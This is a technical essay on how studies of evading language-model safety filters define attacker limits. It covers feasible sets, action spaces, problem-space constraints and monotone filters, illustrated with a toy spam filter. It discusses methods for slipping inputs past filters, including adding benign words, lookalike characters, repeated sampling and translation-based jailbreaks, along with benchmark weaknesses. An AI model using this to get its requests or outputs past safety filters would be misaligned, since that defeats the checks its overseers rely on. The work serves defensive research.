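# Limits on an attacker's edits in studies of evading language-model safety filters

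## What it means to limit an attacker's edits

A safety filter is a classifier, or a language model used as one, that flags or clears text entering or leaving a language model. Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a filter clears what it would have flagged. Email spammers practised evasion long before chat assistants existed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, dates early research attacks on spam filters to 2004. Any study of evasion has to specify which changes the attacker may make. A filter can withstand an attacker who only adds words but fail against one who swaps them, so the claim that a filter is robust has no definite meaning unless the permitted changes are specified.

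### Filters and threat models

A request to a chat assistant may have to pass three checks. An input filter reads the request before the model does. The model may then refuse, because it was trained to decline certain requests. Finally, an output filter reads the answer before the user sees it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes external classifiers like these filters as becoming standard in deployed products, where they help decide whether to allow, block, log or escalate a request. They can account for much of what gets blocked, both harmful and harmless. In one set-up that *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports, the input filter blocked 517 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. It also blocked 24 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test for over-cautious systems, while the model refused only three more on its own.

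An attacker controls every word that an input filter reads but can only influence what an output filter reads, because the model writes it. To get an answer, the attacker must also get past all the checks with the same input, which should be harder than getting past any one of them. How much harder depends on whether the checks fail on the same inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a detector's failures may be correlated with those of the model it monitors.

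A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and permitted edits. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, frames this as a game and calls for stating what each player may do and what each loses by failing. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) considers a model that reads a text and picks one option from a list, and separates attackers by which part of the input they can change. One attacker writes some of the text itself, as the sender of a support ticket does. Another can only append words to the description of a single option, which might happen if the descriptions are in a policy document that other people can edit. A third adds a new option, and a fourth changes the character encoding without changing how the text looks to a reader.

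Studies usually distinguish between white-box access, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box access, where the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's responses to queries. Many cases fall in between. Goodfellow complained that researchers use "black box" inconsistently and asked them to specify the access they allow. Some developers publish the weights of their filters, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a study of filters that read images as well as text, treats white-box access as the realistic assumption for filters whose weights are public.

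An attacker's knowledge and permitted edits are easy to confuse. The permitted edits determine whether a successful input exists, while knowledge mostly affects how quickly the attacker finds it.

### The feasible set

Call the starting input x. The feasible set F(x) contains every modified input that a study allows its attacker to submit, given x. It includes x itself, since the attacker can always leave the input alone. Not every member of the set is any use to the attacker, though. A spammer who deletes the whole message will get an empty email past the filter and sell nothing. So the definition of robustness needs two conditions. Write G(x′) = 1 when x′ still serves the attacker's goal, s(x′) for the filter's harm score, and t for the score at which it flags. Then:

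the filter is robust at x if and only if there is no x′ in F(x) with G(x′) = 1 and s(x′) < t.

For example, a toy spam filter might add up word weights: +3 for "prize", +2 for "claim", −2 for "meeting", −2 for "agenda", and 0 for every other word. It flags any message that scores 4 or more, so it flags "claim prize", which scores 5. An attacker who may add words can add "meeting", which lowers the score to 3. An attacker who may replace words can change "prize" to "award", which lowers it to 2. The filter clears both new messages, though both still convey that there is something to collect and so keep the spammer's goal. The filter therefore fails under either set of allowed edits. If the attacker may change nothing, so that F(x) contains only x, the filter is robust at this message. It is also robust there against an attacker who may add only words of weight 0, because the score stays at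 5.

Enlarging the feasible set can lower a filter's robustness but never raise it. If F₁(x) lies inside F₂(x), then any x′ in F₁(x) that evades the filter is also in F₂(x), so a filter that is robust under the larger set must be robust under the smaller one. The reverse does not follow. A proof of robustness is therefore a stronger result when it covers a larger set, and a successful attack is a stronger result when it needs only a small one.

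The toy filter also shows that neither of two sets has to contain the other. Adding words can never produce "Claim award", because "prize" would still be there, and replacing one word with another can never produce a three-word message. Showing that a filter withstands additions therefore does not show that it withstands replacements.

### Why success rates do not compare

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves the study's stated goal. If one study gets 60% by adding text and another gets 60% by rewording, the matching rates don't show that the filters are equally strong or the attacks equally good, because they measure success with different kinds of edits.

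Even for a single feasible set, the measured rate is only a lower bound on the quantity that matters, the share of starting inputs for which *some* winning x′ exists, because a study counts only the inputs for which its own search found one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one", yet they found papers reporting higher robustness against the stronger attacker. They call this hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete, perhaps because the search got stuck.

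*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which try to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. An earlier study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. The 0.89 came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 0.31 from a single response. If a request succeeds one time in a hundred, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. The methods also differed in what they changed, since one varied the model's sampling settings and left the prompt alone, while the other appended text to the prompt.

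An attacker can sometimes succeed without making any edits. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model, sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting, and counted a request as a success if any response passed. The success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in an earlier evaluation on the same requests had scored 0.88, though with a different judge. The 0.83 probably overstates the danger, since by their own account complying with many of the requests would not violate any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. Still, the toy spam filter gives "Claim prize" a 5 every time, whereas for a model whose responses vary randomly, the threat model should include the number of tries as well as the edits.

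Attack success rates also depend on how success is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. One attack, which relied on translation, succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant the absence of listed refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the response was a specific and convincing answer. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses had merely translated the request back into English. In a separate test, changing the number and arrangement of attempts turned one attack's 32-point lead over another into a 50-point deficit. On a point closer to the feasible set, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a rate for one variant of an attack is incomplete without the spread across the other variants tested. A fair comparison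 therefore requires much more than stating F(x).

### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues sorted the possible limits into five categories, which they call action spaces. They were writing mostly about images, but the categories also apply to text.

| Action space | Where the attacker starts | What the submitted input must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input drawn from the data | A person cannot tell it from the starting input |
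| Content-preserving perturbation | An input drawn from the data | The particular content survives: a photo of one person still shows that person |
| Non-suspicious input | Anywhere | It looks to a person like a real input |
| Content-constrained input | Anywhere | It carries a required payload: some cat or other, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anywhere | Nothing |

Their examples show how these differ. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to preserve the content, or viewers will leave, but can crop the picture or add a border because viewers who want the stream will accept those changes. Someone who hides a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement needs the audio to seem innocuous if a person is in the room to hear it. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone through face recognition can show the camera anything.

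The middle column matters as much as the last one. An attacker who is given a starting input x is limited to F(x). An attacker who chooses the starting input has, in effect, the union of F(x) over every x that would serve the goal, which is usually far larger. A spammer who can choose doesn't need to edit "Claim prize", because "Collect your winnings" already scores 0 on the toy filter. Gilmer and colleagues also describe what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the random starting input is one the classifier already gets wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it. Many also raised the error rate on ordinary inputs, which made them more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended model.

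The five spaces are only partly nested. A change that nobody can see preserves the content, and an input that preserves specific content also carries the general payload. But an ordinary-looking input may carry no payload, and obvious spam can still carry one, so neither of those two spaces contains the other.

### Why a rule needs a scenario

Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic case in which those rules would bind an attacker. They were criticising a literature of well over fifty papers that proposed defences against tiny changes to an image's pixels, often on the grounds that an attacker must go unnoticed. They looked for a real product or system in which the attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. The usual example in that literature was a stop sign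 subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign or knock it over.

They also ran a small experiment on the best available defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defence was designed to withstand small changes to every pixel. When they made quite visible changes to the background alone, leaving the digit readable to anyone, the defence failed completely. Drawing a randomly oriented line across the image also worked, and took a median of six queries to find an error. These results don't refute the original claim, which concerned small changes, but they show that it offered little assurance against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable.

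Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, defended the small-change rule on other grounds. Researchers need to know the right label for an altered image, and hiring people to label each one is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the old label still applies. He sees the rule as a convenience for basic research and says it does not model a real threat. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody presents results obtained under the rule as evidence of security.

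*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a later study, describes a scenario of the kind that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. An attacker makes invisible changes to harmless images and posts them in public places, and a filter then wrongly blocks requests from people who reuse the images. According to the study, the changes must be imperceptible so that users do not notice the tampering and the images keep circulating. This is a real motive for subtlety, but it seems to justify a weaker limit than imperceptibility. Most people who come across such an image have never seen the original, so it only has to look ordinary, which is the non-suspicious case.

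A spammer who can use any wording that delivers the advertisement is a content-constrained attacker, while one who has to deliver a particular message is closer to the content-preserving case. Gilmer and colleagues credit this distinction to earlier work on spam.

A person seeking a forbidden answer from a chat assistant is harder to classify, and Gilmer and colleagues did not try to do so in 2018. Nobody gives this person a prompt to start from, and there is usually no onlooker whom a strange prompt would alarm. That leaves at most the content-constrained case, in which the content to preserve is unusual because the attacker must keep the aim of getting a certain answer but can discard the prompt. Benchmarks do supply a starting prompt. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack turns a base prompt P into a new prompt P′, the model L responds to P′, and a judge J scores that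 response against P, written J(L(P′); P). Since P fixes only the goal, P′ need not share a single word with it. Malware must still run after it is edited, but it is not obvious what could limit P′ in a similar way.

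## Four kinds of limit, and which of them bind prompts

Edited malware must still run, and a study can test whether it does. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) generalized such checks into four limits on an attacker's edits. They focused mainly on software but described attacks on images, audio, PDF files and text in the same terms, so one can ask how well each limit applies to prompts.

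### Objects and their features

Most classifiers compute a list of numbers from an object and score the list. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects, such as messages, files and apps, the problem space, and the set of lists the feature space. A feature mapping φ takes each object x to its list φ(x). In the toy spam filter, φ counts "prize", "claim", "meeting" and "agenda", in that order. "Claim prize" becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), and the filter computes its score of 5 from this list alone.

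An attacker working in feature space looks for a list of changes δ such that the classifier clears φ(x) + δ. Studies of images usually cap the overall size of δ. For software, Pierazzi and colleagues describe a lower and an upper bound on each change separately, lᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ uᵢ. A lower bound of 0 means a feature can rise but not fall, as when an attacker can add function calls to a program but not remove any. If both bounds are 0, the attacker can't change the feature. With bounds of 0 and 1 on all four counts, the toy spammer's best choice is δ = (0, 0, 1, 1), which adds "meeting" and "agenda" and lowers the score from 5 to 1.

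The spammer still has to write a message with those counts. That is easy here, but φ discards information and is often hard to invert. A feature list can match several objects, as with "claim prize" and "Prize: claim", or none. If the filter also recorded the total of its four counts, the total for "claim prize" would be 2. An attack that lowered the total to 1 without changing the counts would describe a message that nobody can write.

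The inverse feature-mapping problem is the problem of finding a real object that has a desired set of features. It is mild for images, because an attacker can calculate how each pixel should change. It is severe for software, where φ is usually neither invertible nor differentiable, so the attacker can't use calculus to work out which line of code to edit. Text read by a neural network falls in between, because the attacker can calculate which way a word's numerical representation should move, but there may be no word with the resulting representation.

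### The four constraints

An attacker who edits a real object x applies a series of transformations T to produce the modified input x′ = T(x). Pierazzi and colleagues ask every study to specify four things about T.

Available transformations are the ways an attacker can automatically add, remove or modify parts of the object. An attacker editing an image may have to keep every pixel value a whole number between 0 and 255. A malware author may be limited to adding function calls that do nothing.

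Preserved semantics means that x and x′ still do the same thing, according to a suite of automated tests. The definition relies on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. A typical test feeds both programs the same input and compares the outputs, and x′ must agree with x on every test. This constraint moves part of the attacker's goal into the feasible set. It excludes the spammer's empty email, for example, which would otherwise require a separate condition on the goal.

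Plausibility means that a person who inspects x′ would take it for a real object of its kind. Tests of plausibility are mostly manual, and earlier researchers often used expert judges.

Robustness to preprocessing concerns automatic steps that don't involve machine learning, such as compressing an image, filtering noise from a recording or deleting code that a program never uses. The formal condition is A(T(x)) = T(x) for every expected step A, so each step must leave the modified object unchanged. This is stricter than an attacker needs, since preprocessing may change an object without stopping it from evading the classifier.

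Two of the attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues fitted into the scheme met the same constraint in different ways. In an attack on a detector of malicious PDFs, the researchers ran the edited files in an isolated environment to check that the malicious network activity was still there, and a file could fail this check. In an attack on text classifiers, the researchers replaced characters with similar-looking ones and words with similar words. They assumed these edits would keep the meaning instead of testing the result.

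### Side effects, and when an attack exists

Satisfying the four constraints usually changes more than the attacker wanted. Someone who adds a function call to gain one harmless-looking feature must also supply its parameters and import the code it depends on, which adds other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, written η. The classifier then scores φ(x) + δ + η instead of φ(x) + δ. The extra features can push the score either way, and in software the attacker generally can't calculate their effect in advance. But if δ was already the best change that the feature-space limits allow, η can't improve the result.

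Ω denotes the limits on δ, and Γ denotes the four constraints on real objects. The authors prove that an attack on real objects can succeed only if some δ within Ω fools the classifier. If a permitted series of edits turns x into an x′ that the classifier clears, then δ†, the features of x′ minus those of x, lies within Ω because Γ is at least as strict as Ω. This makes δ† a successful feature-space attack. A defender who proves that no such δ exists has therefore ruled out every real attack.

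The proof depends on the premise that Γ is at least as strict as Ω. This holds when researchers derive Ω from what real objects permit. It can fail when they choose Ω for convenience, for example by capping the number of changed features at 20, because the proof then doesn't cover an attacker who can change 50.

They also prove a sufficient condition. An attack on real objects exists if a feature-space attack exists and if, for *every* δ within Ω, some permitted edit produces exactly that change in features with no side effects. An attacker who can set each pixel of an image independently can make such edits. One achievable δ that fools the classifier would be enough for an attack to exist, but the condition covers every δ because the attacker may not know which edit produces the one that works. Software often satisfies the first condition but not the second, and then the attacker has to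 search for a real object whose features come close enough.

### The Android study

Pierazzi and colleagues tested these ideas against two malware detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. DREBIN gives each of an app's components, such as permissions and web addresses, a weight and adds up the weights. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about both detectors but could only add code, which came from harmless apps and never ran. The researchers trained each detector on 66% of the apps and attacked only the malware it caught among the rest.

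Every modified app that their tools produced without an error evaded its detector, for both detectors and whether the attack aimed to get just past the threshold or well beyond it. The tools finished without an error for 89.5% of apps in the easiest setting and 73.3% in the hardest. The authors attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype and see no theoretical obstacle. That is plausible, but they did not demonstrate evasion for the apps that failed. The hardened detector, Sec-SVM, also caught fewer malicious apps than DREBIN when the apps were unmodified. Of 5,952 in the test set, Sec-SVM caught 4,108 and DREBIN caught 5,330.

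Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features than evading the other detector, but the finished apps were similar in size and other statistics. The authors conclude that measuring an attacker's effort by changes in feature space overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. They argued that the malware still worked because the added code never ran and so could not interfere with it, but they tested only that the modified apps would install and start. Because every edit added material, a monotone filter, whose harm score can never fall when material is added, would have blocked this attack.

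An earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues added only entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. Pierazzi and colleagues accept that such entries don't change the app's behaviour. They object that preprocessing can detect and remove unused permissions and undeclared classes, and that the earlier study limited the attacker to 20 features, a cap that a real attacker would have no reason to respect. The finding that a detector is easy to evade if it uses the manifest unchecked survives the first objection, but a defender might undo the attack by cleaning up the manifest, without changing the detector. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, rename the fourth constraint "absent artifacts", which emphasises the traces an edit leaves for such a clean-up step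 to find.

### Validity rules

Several of the four constraints cover parts of validity, the requirement that a modified input still be a working or well-formed object of its kind, though none of them has that name. In the PDF attack, a reader program must still be able to parse and open the file, a rule that Pierazzi and colleagues list under plausibility. A program can check this quickly, and the result is rarely disputable.

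In tabular data, validity rules often link one feature to another. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) call a list of features feasible if some raw data could produce it. In their example, four features must add up to 1. The values 0.2, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34 meet this rule. If the first is raised to 0.5 and the last to 0.4, the sum becomes 1.36, which no data could produce, even though each value looks normal on its own. Other rules require an average to lie between the minimum and the maximum, or a ratio to stay within a range.

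Separate bounds on each change cannot express rules like these. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) therefore treats relations between features as a third kind of limit, alongside which features an attacker may change and what range each must stay in. The attacker may not know some of these relations. *TabularBench* (2024) points out that someone who edits a few entries in a record may not know which other features the system computes from them.

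The rules for network traffic are both formal and practical, because the receiver may not understand a packet that breaks the protocol. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) gives the example of TCP flags, which can appear in traffic sent by the TCP protocol but not by UDP, another protocol. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) applied such rules to seven standard attacks on a network intrusion detector. Each record had to have exactly one protocol, which determined the possible services and flags. Depending on the attack, up to 80.3% of the generated examples broke the rules. Removing these examples reduced the measured severity of most attacks by between 52.49% and 99.84%.

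Grini and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules make detectors more robust, but the result may reflect their attacks more than the detectors. They generated examples without regard to the rules and discarded the invalid ones afterwards, whereas a competent attacker would obey the rules during the search. Chernikova and Oprea did so by adjusting linked features together, and found that inserting 12 network connections could change a verdict from malicious to benign. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), examples that obeyed the rules and fooled one model also fooled others, at rates of up to 93% for one method and 100% for another. Invalid examples inflate estimates of vulnerability, but removing them doesn't show how well a detector would withstand an attacker who makes only valid ones.

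Validity also matters for adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a classifier on evasive examples. Feature-space examples are much quicker to make than working programs. For malware, however, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that training on them gave no noticeable protection against a realistic attack, even when the examples obeyed the relations between features and the attack budget was four times as large. The realistic attack changed the features in directions that the feature-space examples had not explored. Bostani, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Constraints in Feature Space*, still favour feature-space examples for Android detectors because generating real apps is too slow for training, provided the examples satisfy the constraints on real malware. The disagreement probably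 depends on how much of Γ a set of feature-space rules can capture.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) compares two ways of training a detector. One shifts each number in a text's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the text inside the system) by at most a small amount ε. The other uses a language model to reword the text. The first method requires no new text, but a shifted embedding may not correspond to any text, and a real rewording may change some of the numbers by more than ε. A detector that withstood every shift of up to ε would therefore be safe only against rewordings whose embeddings stay within that range.

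### The constraints applied to a prompt

| Constraint | Software test | Prompt analogue | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Compare the edit with a list of permitted operations, such as adding code but not removing it | The attacker writes only in the fields open to them | The provider's interface, automatically |
| Preserved semantics | Run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results | The new text says the same thing, or still seeks the same answer | Human readers, or a language model as judge, both with errors |
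| Plausibility | Experts inspect the code | The text looks like something a person would write | A human onlooker, if there is one, or an automatic detector |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Remove unused code and see whether the program changes | The text comes through character normalisation unchanged | The provider, automatically |

Almost any string is a valid prompt. A language model will usually respond to text that is misspelled, ungrammatical or in three languages at once, whereas one wrong character can stop a program from running. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that researchers almost always leave the set of possible attacks on language models unbounded, and that there is no universal standard for which prompts or transformations count as valid. They attribute this to the property being tested. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image,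 so changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack, and it makes sense to keep the altered image close to the original. A language model should not produce certain harmful content for any input, so the starting prompt gives no natural point from which to measure distance.

They do suggest that some prompts should not count. Asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has just supplied may get harmful text back, but it reveals no new weakness. Excluding such prompts is sensible when scoring an attack, though an attacker can still send them.

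Preserved semantics can't be tested for prompts as it can for software. A test suite only samples a program's behaviour, but anyone can rerun it and get a result that doesn't depend on opinion. No program can confirm in this way that a text has kept its meaning. Comparing the language model's response with the request in the original prompt can show whether the attacker got a useful answer, but not whether the two prompts mean the same thing, because a quite different text might get the same answer. The response also needs a judge, and Rando and colleagues note that the models usually used as judges fall short of human judgement and may be open to attack themselves. Tests of preserved meaning for text are therefore estimates, whether they rely on people's ratings or on similarity scores.

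The need to look plausible limits an attacker only if someone or something checks the input. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) cites research with a major bank in which manual checks by staff could deflect attacks, so an attacker there has a reason to keep a record looking normal. It also says that no one had compared the proposed measures of an unnoticeable change in tabular data with human assessments. Usually no one watches a chat user's prompts, but the provider can check them automatically, for instance with a detector that blocks text of high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The limit is then only as strict as the detector.

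Of the four limits, robustness to preprocessing carries over best to prompts. Character normalisation replaces variant forms of a letter with the standard one. If a spammer writes "prize" in unusual lookalike characters, the toy filter gives the word no weight, but a filter that normalises the text first counts it as usual. The provider can easily normalise every message, and the attacker can't prevent it. Normalisation has no effect on a spammer who writes "award" instead, because that word is already in standard characters.

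The other remaining validity rules are length limits and message format. A length limit makes the feasible set finite but still very large. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, and chat assistants accept far longer inputs. Message format is the fixed structure in which a provider places the user's text, with marks that separate it from the developer's instructions and the model's replies. If the provider enforces this structure, it limits where the attacker's words can go, but not which words the attacker can use.

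Limits on the available transformations can firmly constrain an attacker who supplies only part of the input. *Antares-Smaug* gives the case of an attacker who can append words to the description of one option. The other options and the rest of the prompt belong to other people, and the system can prevent the attacker from changing them. A chat user who writes the whole message has no such restriction, so if a study allows that user only to add words to a given request, the researchers have imposed the limit.

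## Add-only edits and filters whose score cannot fall

Researchers who study spam and malware often limit the attacker to add-only edits, which can insert material anywhere but cannot remove or alter anything. They do this because removing material can destroy what the attacker wants to deliver, while adding material usually leaves the message or program intact. Deleting "prize" from a spam message may remove the offer, and deleting a function call from malware may make the program crash or do no harm.

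If an attacker can only add material to a message, and a filter's harm score can never fall when material is added, then provably no number of additions will get a flagged message past the filter. However, such a filter can't lower a message's score for anything harmless it contains.

### From good words to borrowed code

In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both add up word weights, as the toy spam filter does. One of them, a naive Bayes filter, computes a word's weight as

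log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

so a word that is more common in legitimate email gets a negative weight. The other, a maximum entropy filter, chooses all its weights together to separate the two kinds of message.

To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. An attacker with no feedback from the filter needed 150 words or fewer to do this, and one who could send test messages needed 30. Adding random dictionary words instead made spam look more like spam, because many spammers were already padding their messages with random words.

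The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. Its most negative weight was almost five times as large, which suggests that it should be easier to fool, but attackers without feedback generally needed more words to get past it because they had trouble guessing which words carried the large weights. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining reduced the damage from added words.

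Later researchers added material to files, as *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) recounts. One group inserted content into malicious PDFs and lowered their median score on the PDFrate detector from nearly 100% to about 33%. Another group evaded the phishing-page classifier then used in Chrome by adding features associated with harmless pages. The Android attacks described earlier also added material, in the form of manifest entries or code from harmless apps.

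In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) asked in which direction an attacker could easily change each feature of a Windows program. An attacker can add an import for a library that the program never uses, but an attacker who removes an import has to find another way to do what the library did. Ransomware has to read and write most of the files on a disk, so its author can't easily avoid those operations. An attacker can strip a trusted company's signature from a program but can't obtain one, so the researchers recorded the feature as "not signed by this company", which an attacker can only switch on. They discarded features that an attacker can change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts.

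These are judgements about how much effort an attacker would need. Incer and colleagues accept that an attacker could probably remove an import with enough work, and they aim to make evasion difficult rather than impossible.

### The order that edits create

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) define this kind of limit generally in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. Let M be the set of permitted edits, and let P ≤ P′ mean that some series of edits from M turns P into P′. The feasible set F(P) then contains exactly those P′ for which P ≤ P′.

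If M contains only additions, then "claim prize" ≤ "claim prize meeting". P ≤ P for every P, because the attacker can leave P unchanged. If P ≤ P′ and P′ ≤ P″, then P ≤ P″, because the attacker can make one series of edits after the other. Some pairs are not comparable. For example, no additions turn "claim prize" into "meeting agenda", or the reverse. If M also lets the attacker rearrange words, then "claim prize" ≤ "prize claim" and "prize claim" ≤ "claim prize", although these are different messages.

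This order can't express a budget because it allows edits to follow one another. If an attacker may add at most 20 features, the order still allows a second round of 20 additions, which produces a program 40 additions from the original and outside the budget. The definition therefore suits attackers who can add as much as they like. Gimenez and colleagues argue that malware authors can do this, since nobody looks at a program's binary content and a bloated program works as well as a small one.

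Now let U be the set of messages that a filter flags at threshold t, meaning those with s(P) ≥ t. The filter resists every series of permitted edits at that threshold if

P ≤ P′ and s(P) ≥ t together imply s(P′) ≥ t.

This is the same as requiring U to be closed upward, meaning that if U contains a message, it also contains every message that permitted edits can produce from it. The condition is slightly stricter than the earlier definition of robustness, which ignored any P′ that no longer served the attacker's goal. For example, if a spammer adds "this offer is a joke" to a flagged message, the filter must still flag it, even though the edited message may no longer sell anything.

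A score s is monotone in this order if P ≤ P′ implies s(P) ≤ s(P′). This holds exactly when the flagged set is closed upward at every threshold. If s is monotone, then for any P ≤ P′ with s(P) ≥ t, we have s(P′) ≥ s(P) ≥ t, so the filter also flags P′. Conversely, suppose the flagged set is closed upward at every threshold, and take any P ≤ P′. The filter flags P at the threshold t = s(P), so it also flags P′, which means s(P′) ≥ s(P).

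A filter can resist additions at a single threshold even if its score isn't monotone. For example, a filter might give the two-word message "claim prize" a 9, every other message containing both words a 6, and everything else a 0. At a threshold of 4, it flags every message that contains both words, so adding more words can't get such a message past it. But its score isn't monotone, because adding "meeting" to "claim prize" lowers the score from 9 to 6. If the provider raises the threshold to 7 to reduce false alarms, that addition gets the message past the filter.

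If the flagged set is upward-closed, the defender has a certificate for every flagged message, meaning a proof that no edit in the feasible set can change the verdict, and doesn't need to search for attacks on each one. The certificate covers only changes from flagged to cleared, so anyone can still get a harmless message flagged by adding "claim prize" to it.

### Features that additions can lower

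Gimenez and colleagues also prove, in their Proposition 1, that a filter that scores a feature list φ(P) with a classifier f is robust if φ and f are both monotone. They compare lists entry by entry, so one list is at most another if none of its entries is larger than the corresponding entry in the other. If P ≤ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) because φ is monotone, and so f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)) because f is monotone. The proof does not depend on the threshold, so the filter is robust at every threshold.

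An attacker can lower a monotone classifier's score by adding content if the additions lower its features. Histograms, which record proportions, are the usual example. In "claim prize", the word "prize" makes up half of the message. After the spammer adds "meeting agenda", it makes up a quarter. The count of "prize" is still 1, but the word now adds less to the spam score of a filter that gives its proportion a positive weight. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes histograms of the bytes in a program's readable text. An attacker can't easily remove that text but can dilute it by adding more.

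Gimenez and colleagues tested detectors on EMBER and on 40 features they picked because an attacker without the source code would struggle to reduce them. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught. In the table, AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. "Resisted" is the share of samples that no attack got past the detector.

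| Detector | AUC, 40 chosen features | Resisted | AUC, EMBER | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone detectors resisted slightly fewer attacks than the ordinary ones, so the constraint did not help there. On the chosen features, both monotone detectors resisted every attack, as Proposition 1 predicts, but so did the ordinary neural network, with a far better AUC. A stronger attack might still defeat the ordinary network, but no attack can defeat the monotone one as long as the attacker can't lower any of the 40 features. Against the attacks in this test, though, most of the protection came from the choice of features.

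### Whether every robust filter is monotone

Gimenez and colleagues also claim a converse, that every robust classifier is a monotone classifier on suitably chosen features. Their Proposition 2 states that if f is robust with features φ, then there are functions g and h such that

f∘φ = (f∘h)∘(g∘φ), where f∘h is monotone.

Here g turns the original feature list into a new one, and h turns the new list back into a list in the original form, which f can score.

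The proof ranks the original feature lists by score and chooses g so that a list with a higher score gets larger new features. For each new list, h returns one of the original lists that g maps to it. These all have the same score, so applying g and then h to a list doesn't change its score. Larger new features always mean a higher score, so f∘h is monotone.

The proof also includes the claim that, because the classifier is robust, P ≤ P′ implies that φ(P) ranks no higher than φ(P′). This claim requires robustness at every threshold, but the paper's definition of robustness fixes a single threshold. For example, the filter that scores 9 and 6 is robust at a threshold of 4, yet it ranks "claim prize" above "claim prize meeting".

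The proposition is still true because the rest of the proof doesn't use that assertion, so it also holds for filters that aren't robust. If g computes the filter's score and that score is the only new feature, then f∘h returns the feature unchanged, so it is monotone. This construction works for the original toy spam filter, which a spammer can defeat by adding "meeting". Robust and fragile filters differ in whether permitted edits can lower the *new* features, and the proposition as stated places no condition on that.

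The argument can be repaired in two ways. If the classifier is robust at every threshold, the disputed step is valid, and permitted edits can't lower the new features. If the classifier is robust at only one threshold, its verdict can replace its score, with 1 for flagged and 0 for cleared. No permitted edit can then change a 1 to a 0, so the verdict is monotone even though the score may not be.

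Either repair allows the new feature to be the detector's own output, so "every robust detector is monotone" then means little more than that each robust detector's flagged set is closed upward. The result doesn't show that a good robust detector is monotone in the features its developers started with, or how to find better features. It does mean that developers who insist on a monotone filter rule out no robust filter in principle, provided they can redefine the features. Herzog and colleagues cite the result as showing that monotonicity is necessary for robustness to additions, but elsewhere in their paper they correctly describe a monotone score as a stronger property than an unchanged verdict.

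### Repairing the spam filter

The toy spam filter's word counts can only rise when a spammer adds text, so the negative weights of "meeting" and "agenda" are the whole problem. Setting them to zero gives

s(x) = 3 × (count of "prize") + 2 × (count of "claim").

No addition can lower this score, so "claim prize" stays at 5 or more, above the threshold of 4.

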